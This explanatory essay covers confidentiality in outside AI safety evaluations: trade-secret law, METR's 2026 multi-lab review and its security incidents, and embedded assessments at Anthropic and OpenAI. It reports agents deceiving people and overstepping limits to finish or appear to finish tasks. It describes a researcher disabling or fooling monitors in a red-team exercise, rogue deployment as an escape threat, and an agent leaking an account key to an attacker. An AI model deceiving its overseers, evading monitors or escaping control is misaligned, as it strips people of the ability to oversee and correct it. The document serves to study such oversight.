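Because the use of a trade secret is hard to prove, some employers have asked courts to act before it happens. They argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the person will inevitably use the old employer's secrets, even unintentionally.

The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a PepsiCo manager who knew its pricing and marketing plans for the coming year, accepted a job at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade competed with PepsiCo's sports drink. The federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months. PepsiCo did not have to show that he had revealed anything. The judges doubted that he could make decisions about Gatorade without relying on what he knew, and they noted that he had not been fully candid about his move.

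California courts do not accept this argument, though it fits a seconded reviewer well. An engineer who has spent a month reading a rival's graders can't simply set that knowledge aside when they go back to designing graders. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock maker tried to stop a former sales executive from working for a competitor. The state appeals court refused, reasoning that the doctrine would turn an ordinary confidentiality agreement into a promise not to compete.

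California has long treated noncompete agreements as void, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. In 2008 the state's supreme court refused to make an exception for narrow restrictions, in a case where the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had made a tax manager agree not to work for certain clients for 18 months after leaving. Since 2024 state law has also made these agreements unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, and an employee can sue an employer who tries to enforce one.

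The Defend Trade Secrets Act also bars judges from stopping someone from taking a job, or attaching conditions to the job, merely because of what the person knows. A judge needs evidence of threatened misappropriation, such as the copying that xAI alleged against Li.

### What a host could enforce against a returning reviewer

In some respects a host would be in a stronger position than xAI was. OpenAI could say that its recruits had taken any files before they worked for it, but a home lab could not say this of a reviewer it employs throughout the secondment. If the reviewer used the host's method after returning to work at the home lab, the lab could be liable as the employer. It would also struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect a breach of confidence, since it had sent the reviewer to see the host's secrets under a confidentiality agreement. The host would still have to prove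 that someone disclosed or used the method.

California enforces ordinary confidentiality agreements even after the person changes jobs, so the host could hold the reviewer to one. But its terms can be too broad. xAI's agreement covers any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a state appeals court refused to enforce terms so sweeping that they kept a former employee out of his whole field. A host would do better to record which methods each reviewer saw. The record would help the host identify the secret in court, but it would also be useful to anyone who stole it, so the host should keep the only copy.

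The home lab should sign too. It could promise not to ask the reviewer about the host's methods, to refuse any such information the reviewer offered, and to report any leak. These promises would partly make up for the law's weakness on passive receipt, because the host could sue for breach of contract without proving misappropriation. The contract could also set damages in advance, provided the amount was reasonable, so that the host would not have to prove what the remembered information was worth.

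A project bar would keep the reviewer off certain work at the home lab, such as designing graders, for a fixed time. The home lab can agree to this fairly easily because it assigns its employees' work. In 2020 California's supreme court held that judges should weigh the benefits and harms of restrictions that businesses accept in their dealings with each other, instead of striking them down automatically. A six-month bar on work closely related to what the reviewer saw would therefore have a reasonable chance of being upheld, though a court might apply the stricter employment rule if the bar seriously limited the reviewer's career. The host may never be able to prove what a reviewer remembered, but work assignments and code changes would show whether the home lab had kept its promise.

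The bar would no longer protect the host if the reviewer resigned. A third lab that hired the reviewer would have made no promise to the host, and in California neither the host nor the home lab could normally enforce a cooling-off period against the reviewer. The home lab could offer full pay for staying away from competing work, but the reviewer could turn it down for a better offer. The host would then have to rely on the confidentiality agreement, and a breach would be difficult to prove. It could warn the new employer in writing about the reviewer's duty of confidence, which would make it harder for that company to claim later that it did not know.

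The labs could agree not to hire one another's reviewers, but that could break antitrust law. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over agreements not to approach each other's employees. The settlement allowed such restrictions where a legitimate collaboration reasonably needed them. A narrow agreement covering only recent reviewers might qualify. A lab that adopted its own policy, as KPMG did after hiring inspectors from its regulator, would run less risk because it would not be making an agreement with a competitor.

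Neutral staff in California would be just as free to leave for a lab, so a private review body could not copy every restriction that a public regulator imposes. A voluntary review has no judge to restrict reviewers' later work, as judges can for people who inspect an opponent's code in a lawsuit. Congress could set a cooling-off period for reviewers, and a clear federal statute would override California's ban.

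## METR's review of four AI companies, early 2026

A lab may prefer a neutral reviewer to a rival's engineer, because it could never prove what the engineer remembered. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to its best internal models and to unpublished information. METR's resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, assessed whether AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could escape the control of the companies using them.

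METR sells no AI models and accepts no money from AI companies or donations from frontier lab employees, but it makes heavy use of free access to the companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that this access is worth millions of dollars and makes METR less independent than its refusal of cash suggests.

### From internal models to a joint report

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, and almost everything the companies shared would have interested a competitor. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Each also described what its models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the evidence also included details of the models' architecture, the incentives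 that training had created, and incidents the companies had reported privately.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and could have the others removed or made anonymous. After that, METR wrote the joint report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. It sent the draft to notify them, not to ask for their approval, but made minor corrections and additions in response. Because the draft went to four competitors, each needed to clear the non-public facts about itself beforehand.

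The joint report did not need any company's approval. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval, and such terms still exist. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it did neither. A veto would do more damage in a joint review, because one company could also block conclusions about its three competitors.

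### What the companies could withhold

METR offered every participant a "silent exit". Until a company had approved some of its non-public information for publication, it could leave for any reason without the public finding out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company joined the pilot and dropped out when METR found something embarrassing. The option may also have weakened METR's position in arguments about redactions, since a company unhappy with them could still leave. But without it, cautious companies might never have joined such an untried process. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) identifies a general weakness in independent evaluation, which is that it depends on the goodwill of a few companies that largely decide what outsiders test and what they may publish.

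The report opens with a redaction summary statement, a short notice about whether missing information affects the conclusions. In it, METR states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from cases noted in the text. Readers can rely on the conclusions without seeing the confidential information behind them, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. METR acknowledges that the companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not flag every such removal.

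Anonymity gives limited protection in a group of four. If METR wrote that one unnamed developer had a weak monitor, each of the other companies could narrow it down to three, and an engineer who had recently joined from one of those three might know which it was.

METR also chose to limit what it contested and published. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question. It tried to avoid inviting salient comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR explains that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

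The lack of comparisons also protected commercial secrets, because a competitor's product team would want a ranking of unreleased models. But it spared the companies public pressure to catch up with the safest of them. INPO keeps its grades private too, but a poor grade can raise a utility's insurance premiums. METR had no comparable penalty to impose, and it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

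*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, so that a company could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers whether the redactions mattered. Even honest redactions can remove a great deal. In November 2026, Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

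When a company redacts the details of a monitoring method to keep them from its rivals, those rivals can't adopt the method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly because AI companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, adds that labs have tried to share such evidence privately and found it very difficult, for social and legal reasons. A detailed public report could therefore partly replace a seconded engineer by showing every lab what has worked at the others.

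### What METR found

METR examined whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

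The agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, though, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them.

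One finding shows how a neutral reviewer can use a secret without passing it on. METR used what it learned about the models' architecture to report that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The finding matters for safety because a monitor can read written reasoning, but it reveals very little to a competitor about how any of the models is built.

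For other findings, METR had to rely on what the companies told it. They said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. A reviewer with access to the graders might have been able to check this. The companies also supplied the private incident reports, so METR could not rule out incidents that they had missed or left out.

In March, a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past some of its monitors, in an exercise that an Anthropic employee had started separately. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models, whose reasoning the companies can read, would find this very hard to do. METR had no equivalent test of the monitors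 at Google, Meta or OpenAI, so its evidence about them was weaker.

The conclusions were also likely to go out of date quickly, because METR expected agents to become capable of much more robust rogue deployments within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Regular reviews let a reviewer see more, but they also leave it holding more of the companies' confidential information.

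### How METR guards the companies' secrets

METR has described its protections as they stood on 17 February 2026, the day after the assessment window opened.

| Protection | How it works | Main leak it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Six confidentiality levels | Labels on documents and chat channels range from public to restricted within METR | A colleague sharing something by mistake |
| Codenames | Staff call an unreleased model by an animal name such as "playful-panda", and its developer "playful-panda lab" | Someone overhearing a conversation or seeing a stray message |
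| Access by project | Only the researchers evaluating a model can query it or read its answers | An insider collecting secrets, or an intruder using one person's account |
| Practice questioning | New staff rehearse their answers to sensitive questions | A slip in conversation |
| Device controls | Staff use phishing-resistant logins, and METR's computers run only approved programs | Stolen passwords and malicious software |
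| Logs | Automated rules look for compromised accounts and unusual access to data | A theft in progress, by an outsider or an insider |

Much of this effort goes into preventing accidental disclosures. METR warns its staff that a meeting title may show up on the display outside a conference room, and that a bet on a public forecasting site can reveal inside knowledge. Truthful denials can also give information away. If a researcher says that METR has no access to the new models of three labs and then declines to comment on a fourth, the listener can guess that METR has access to the fourth lab's model. The practice sessions prepare staff for such questions.

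Accidental leaks are a danger for METR because its staff mix with people from the labs. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Codenames help if someone from a lab overhears a conversation, but less so if that person works for the lab being discussed and recognises its model from the description.

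The controls do less to protect confidential information that researchers remember after they leave. METR checks candidates' backgrounds and references before hiring them, but none of the protections in the table restricts where a researcher works next. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, though these would be hard to enforce in California.

### The security incidents of March and May 2026

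In August 2026 METR explained how the two near-misses mentioned earlier happened. It had investigated both with its security consultants and believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The March theft began with a researcher who had no access to sensitive material and was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account for public models, and the agent gave it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000, which the model's developer had given METR for free.

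That comes to nearly $29,000 a day. METR did not notice at first because its own evaluations use models so heavily. It also had no way to put a spending limit on the key. It has since tightened its rules on using personal servers and added spending alerts where it can.

In early May, about two weeks before the joint report came out, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and they tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

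Around the same time, a bug in the public website where METR displays records of its tests made it possible to reach unpublished results. The site's database should have held nothing sensitive, but METR had mistakenly included some data from sensitive models. METR took the site down in its first response to the attack, then put it back up a few days later without spotting the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. The hackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or reached any non-public data.

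The limits on access worked in March because the careless researcher had no confidential material to expose. In May they did not protect some sensitive data because someone had stored it outside the restricted area. That data came from METR's second-highest category, which includes the outputs of private models. METR has no evidence that either attack exposed anything in its highest category, which covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

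METR has since separated its public websites from its internal systems, hired a head of security and begun monitoring its keys for unusual use.

### Four companies' secrets in one place

The attacks would have mattered far more if METR had lost what it held on all four companies. If each review body had a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, four bodies reviewing one lab each would have about a 19% chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.95⁴), but most breaches would expose a single lab. One body reviewing all four labs would have only a 5% chance of a breach, but that breach could expose every lab. On average, 0.2 labs a year would lose their secrets under either arrangement.

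The 5% would probably differ between one large body and four small ones. The large body can afford better security, but it is also a more attractive target, because a thief who got everything could sell each lab's secrets to the other three. METR lists only 27 technical staff on its website, which is few for a body that has to protect such valuable secrets.

METR separates the information it holds by project. If the barriers between projects work, a thief who takes over one researcher's account gets only one project's secrets, much as if a separate body had reviewed each lab. Some people still need to cross these barriers, such as the administrators who manage everyone's access, so METR gives administrators dedicated accounts with extra protection. A joint report also requires someone to know a good deal about all the companies. Before METR could state that the redactions left its conclusions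 intact, its staff had to compare those conclusions with what each company had removed.

The barriers are weaker against METR's own staff, who could leak what they know, as PCAOB inspectors did. Staff may also learn several labs' methods as they move between projects. METR could limit this exposure by assigning each researcher permanently to one lab, but a researcher who has seen how one lab monitors its agents is better at spotting what another lab's monitors miss. The same researcher may also recommend the first lab's method to the second without remembering where the idea came from.

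## METR's staff inside Anthropic, August to October 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic. The essay argues that AI companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would cover Anthropic's safety practices. Reuters quoted Amodei as saying that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control".

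Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators who work inside the company can look for what it left out.

By then, METR had had staff at Anthropic for a month, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This was a hard test of Amodei's promise because the best evidence on that question is also what a rival would most like to see.

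### The argument over publication

A month after Amodei's essay, the labs and their evaluators were still negotiating over what the evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. OpenAI had promised evaluators "editorial independence" only days after the essay. The same people said both labs wanted strict control until at least 5 October (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

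Anthropic answered that this account did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models work.

That exception has some justification, because a newcomer may mistake a harmless quirk for a serious fault. But a company can correct mistakes by commenting on a draft, as the four companies in METR's earlier review did, and protect its secrets with a right to redact. A right to approve the report also lets the company withhold it merely because the findings are damaging.

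Approval would matter most for a firm that Anthropic also pays. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying for the work, although it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, the company under review both pays for the report and approves it.

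Someone with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that the information labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. When it does, a lab that uses a redaction right to protect its intellectual property will also remove some of the information needed to judge risk, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### The terms of October

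METR set out its principles for working with AI companies on 14 October, the day after the Reuters story. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, and Anthropic was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

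METR's six-person team can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk-assessment staff, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic supplied the team's computers and workspace, and it cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

If METR's staff read confidential files only on Anthropic's computers, both sides are better protected, because METR need not store copies and hackers like those who probed its systems in May would find less to steal. But a company can usually monitor the computers it issues. Anthropic could learn which files the evaluators opened and what they had begun to suspect, unless it agreed not to look at the logs or let only its security staff see them.

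Anthropic set conditions for the evaluators too. They need expertise in assessing frontier models, including knowledge of how tests can mislead. They should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

METR easily meets the financial part, because it takes no payment from AI companies. It is less clear whether METR meets the operational part, because it relies on free access to the companies' models. Anthropic gave it free tokens (the units companies use to measure model usage) for this assessment, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Accenture is in nearly the opposite position, because Anthropic pays it, but a large consulting firm can survive losing one client.

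Anthropic also said it would keep some evidence from the public because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It wants evaluators to see this material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

METR's principles allow for redactions by companies but require honesty with readers about them. METR may disclose whether a company used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. In the assessment that followed, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrower right that covers only sensitive information. METR could not overrule a redaction it thought excessive.

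These terms are compatible with Amodei's promise, which covered key findings. METR could publish any conclusion it reached, but Anthropic could remove most of the justification for it.

### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff, and published its assessment on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

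The data went well beyond anything in the 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes metrics on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed figures on headcount and staff's use of AI.

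Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could turn down individual requests but still gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

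The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. It combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices in the analysis, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

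Including models from all developers gave a lower figure of 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Inside access mattered even for this part of the analysis, because an outside tester would have had neither the scores nor the dates for Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models could be read as showing one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. The internal models made a lasting acceleration look more likely. METR placed each unreleased model on the timeline at the date when most Anthropic employees could start using it.

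METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from AI. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. Tadepalli argues that if AI lets researchers think of and code more experiments, the company has good reason to buy more compute to run them, and some of the resulting progress is due to the extra compute. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. As a rough illustration, if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

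One could reply that AI also deserves credit for the extra compute if the company bought it only because AI had made it useful. The disagreement is partly about how to assign credit, but it also depends on how much compute Anthropic gave its researchers and when. Outsiders lack the detailed records needed to check this.

### A sentence in Anthropic's risk report

The clearest benefit of METR's access was that it could compare a sentence in Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 with the private version. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

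METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It thought that calling the figure about two would have been more informative than calling it below two. The published sentence accurately summarized Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would have thought the company was further from two than it was.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to that number. One of the policy's thresholds is met when overall progress reaches twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra did not take part in her METR colleagues'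 assessment or see the unredacted version.

In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR compared a private document with the public version and told readers where the wording could mislead them. It did not have to publish a training method to do this. A lab could allow this kind of check with little risk to its secrets, although the evaluator would still have to read the full document.

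### What METR could not discuss

METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence for them. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The summary below combines Bot Mutiny's account of that table with what Brinsa, Cotra and Mowshowitz report.

| Question | What METR could publish | What it had to leave out |
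|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The overall estimate and the benchmark trend, including internal models | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of the acceleration comes from AI? | The 80% guess, remarks from researchers and informal staff polls | Much of the reasoning behind the guess |
| Could progress accelerate further? | The conclusion that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent it | Details of the bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models |

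The information in the last column would be useful to a competitor. An estimate of algorithmic progress would show how much of Anthropic's improvement came from better methods and how much from more compute. A rival whose methods were improving more slowly would know it was missing something. A list of bottlenecks would show where Anthropic was stuck and, by omission, which obstacles it had overcome. Competitors could learn from a forecast for a future model how strong a product they would soon face. Sharing that forecast could also raise the antitrust concerns that apply to talks between labs.

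METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. To take an invented example, if the table had an entry for "the effect of running short of expert-written training tasks", a rival would learn from the label alone that Anthropic relied on such tasks and worried about running out.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, admitted that the redactions would make it harder for outsiders to check METR's work. He defended them, saying the material had commercial value and competitors could use it to speed up their own research, according to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites.

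Anthropic has a serious reason to redact its methods. Its chief executive, Amodei, thinks AI is advancing too fast, and publishing a method that sped up rivals would make that problem worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell which motive decided a particular case. The redactions also remove evidence that lawmakers would want when judging whether Amodei is right that AI needs to slow down.

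Readers, including competitors, can still infer a good deal from the published figures. Cotra started from the finding that the pace of overall progress had doubled while growth in training compute had not sped up, which implies that methods were improving at more than twice the old rate. If methods and compute had once contributed equally, for example, a total of 1 + 1 = 2 would have become 1 + 3 = 4, so the contribution from methods would have tripled. Cotra estimated that methods were improving two to three times as fast as before.

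Research depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up in methods must have required a larger speed-up in labour. In a simple model where compute and labour matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had put their own speed-up at about twelve times on average, though METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

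A rival can use this arithmetic to estimate how much Anthropic gains from AI, which might persuade it to invest more in automating research. The arithmetic does not show how Anthropic achieves those gains. The redactions therefore seem to have protected Anthropic's methods better than they protected the size of its advantage.

The redactions also left the public to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the assessment, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Officials could instead read it on Anthropic's premises, as NRC staff read INPO's evaluations at the plants. Either way, someone other than METR and Anthropic could check whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions, without a rival getting access to it.

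### The check that Anthropic dropped

Besides redacting what METR had already seen, Anthropic could stop an inquiry before it reached a result. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion.

How Anthropic divides its compute is commercially sensitive, because the figures would help a rival estimate how large its next training run could be. Checking the division is also one of the few ways to test a lab's claims about how much it invests in safety, and without that check the public has to rely on Anthropic's own account. METR could have reported safety's share as a single percentage, or reported only whether it was above or below an agreed figure, and kept the underlying numbers private.

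METR told its readers that the check had been dropped. It also noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Lab observers and a bar on working at two labs

Anthropic and OpenAI also feared that evaluators would remember one lab's methods and take them to a rival, which redacting a report would not prevent. One of Reuters' sources described two measures under discussion. Lab employees could observe the embedded teams as they worked, and the labs could bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

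An observer would be good at stopping evaluators from photographing screens or opening files unrelated to the review, but evaluators could still remember the material they were allowed to see.

Researchers who think their company is understating a risk may not say so to an evaluator while a colleague sits beside them taking notes. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the acceleration came from AI, so METR needed to hear their disagreements with one another, and perhaps with the company's published view.

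Observers would also learn which runs and records interested the evaluators. If they reported this to the managers under review, the lab could prepare its answers, much as KPMG prepared for the audits on the leaked list. The lab would do better to keep observers out of interviews, have them report only to its security staff, and use them only where evaluators handle the most sensitive files. Observing would also take up the time of staff who understand the material, because only they can tell whether a request goes beyond the review.

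A ban on working at two labs at once would address a different leak. An evaluator who spends Monday at Anthropic and Tuesday at OpenAI may mention Anthropic's methods to OpenAI without meaning to. But evaluators could still finish at one lab on a Friday and start at another the next Monday with everything fresh in their minds, so the ban would also need to require a gap between assignments to achieve much.

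By the rough estimate given earlier, a common gain in training efficiency was worth about two months of ordinary progress in early 2025. A secret of that size would lose much of its value over a two-month gap, and a shorter gap might be enough if the whole industry is now moving faster. Secrets behind the rarer large gains would still be valuable after the gap.

The bar would require many more evaluators. Placing six at each of four labs would take 24 people, and METR lists 27 technical staff in total. With a two-month gap after each eleven-week assignment, each evaluator would be embedded only about 56% of the time, so the same coverage would take nearly 1.8 times as many people. Between assignments, they could do other work, such as developing tests, provided it kept them away from the other labs' secrets. Few qualified people are available to hire, since Anthropic wants evaluators who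 understand the subtle ways models can mislead a test.

The bar would also both help and hurt independence. People who split their time between labs can compare them, and are less likely to accept one lab's habits as normal. People who stay at one lab for a long time learn its systems well, but may come to share its assumptions, become friends with its staff, or want to work there.

One member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Neither measure Reuters described would address such an offer. A promise by each lab not to recruit its own evaluators, like KPMG's policy on its regulators' staff, would address it without reducing candour.

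A bar on individual evaluators also leaves METR, their employer, free to work with several labs. METR would still hold information on all of them, so it would still need the codenames and barriers between projects that it already uses.

### Evaluators in Amodei's proposed law

All these arrangements were voluntary. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would require frontier labs to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The legislation would also let the government block risky training.

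A legal duty to admit evaluators would help them most in disputes like the one over the compute check, which Anthropic could drop because METR was there by invitation. Under such a duty, a lab that refused a check might have to explain why to a regulator, and evaluators would have less reason to fear losing access if they complained about a redaction. The duty would also apply to competitors, so no lab would expose its methods to evaluators while its rivals did not.

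Amodei also suggests that a lab should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. METR spent 78 days at Anthropic and published a week later, 85 days in all. A review of that size would just fit within a 90-day wait if the evaluators were already in place and the lab did not spend weeks negotiating redactions.

A statute that gave evaluators access but let each lab decide what they could publish would leave the most contested part of METR's assessment unchanged. Congress could have a regulator read the evidence in private and settle disputes over redactions. It would also have to allow for the shortage of evaluators, because requiring every frontier lab to admit them from the same day would take more experienced people than METR has. Labs might then use whichever firms were available, including new ones whose reports Anthropic, for one, now insists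 on approving.

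## OpenAI's embedded assessments, November 2026

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI put more weight than Anthropic on limiting what evaluators could see. Anthropic gave METR's team nearly the same access as its own risk staff, then redacted much of the evidence METR wanted to publish.

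On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles included giving the company time to fix problems before assessors published them.

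### The four agreements

Under the November agreements, each of the four organisations has its own question to investigate and receives the material OpenAI thinks that question requires. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement, which says that between them the organisations will receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documents and discussions with staff. The table combines the quoted extracts with information from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

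| Organisation | Question | Team and duration, where known | Main material opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI's safeguards notice? | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internal workings reveal about faults that arise in training? | A group of interpretability researchers | Model internals |
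| METR | Did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in ways its tests and monitors missed? | – | Checkpoints, records of training and test attempts, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | Six weeks on site from early December | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |

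Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, can also read the raw reasoning of the models, at least one of which is for internal use only. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

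METR and OpenAI have a preliminary agreement for another assessment, covering OpenAI's monitors.

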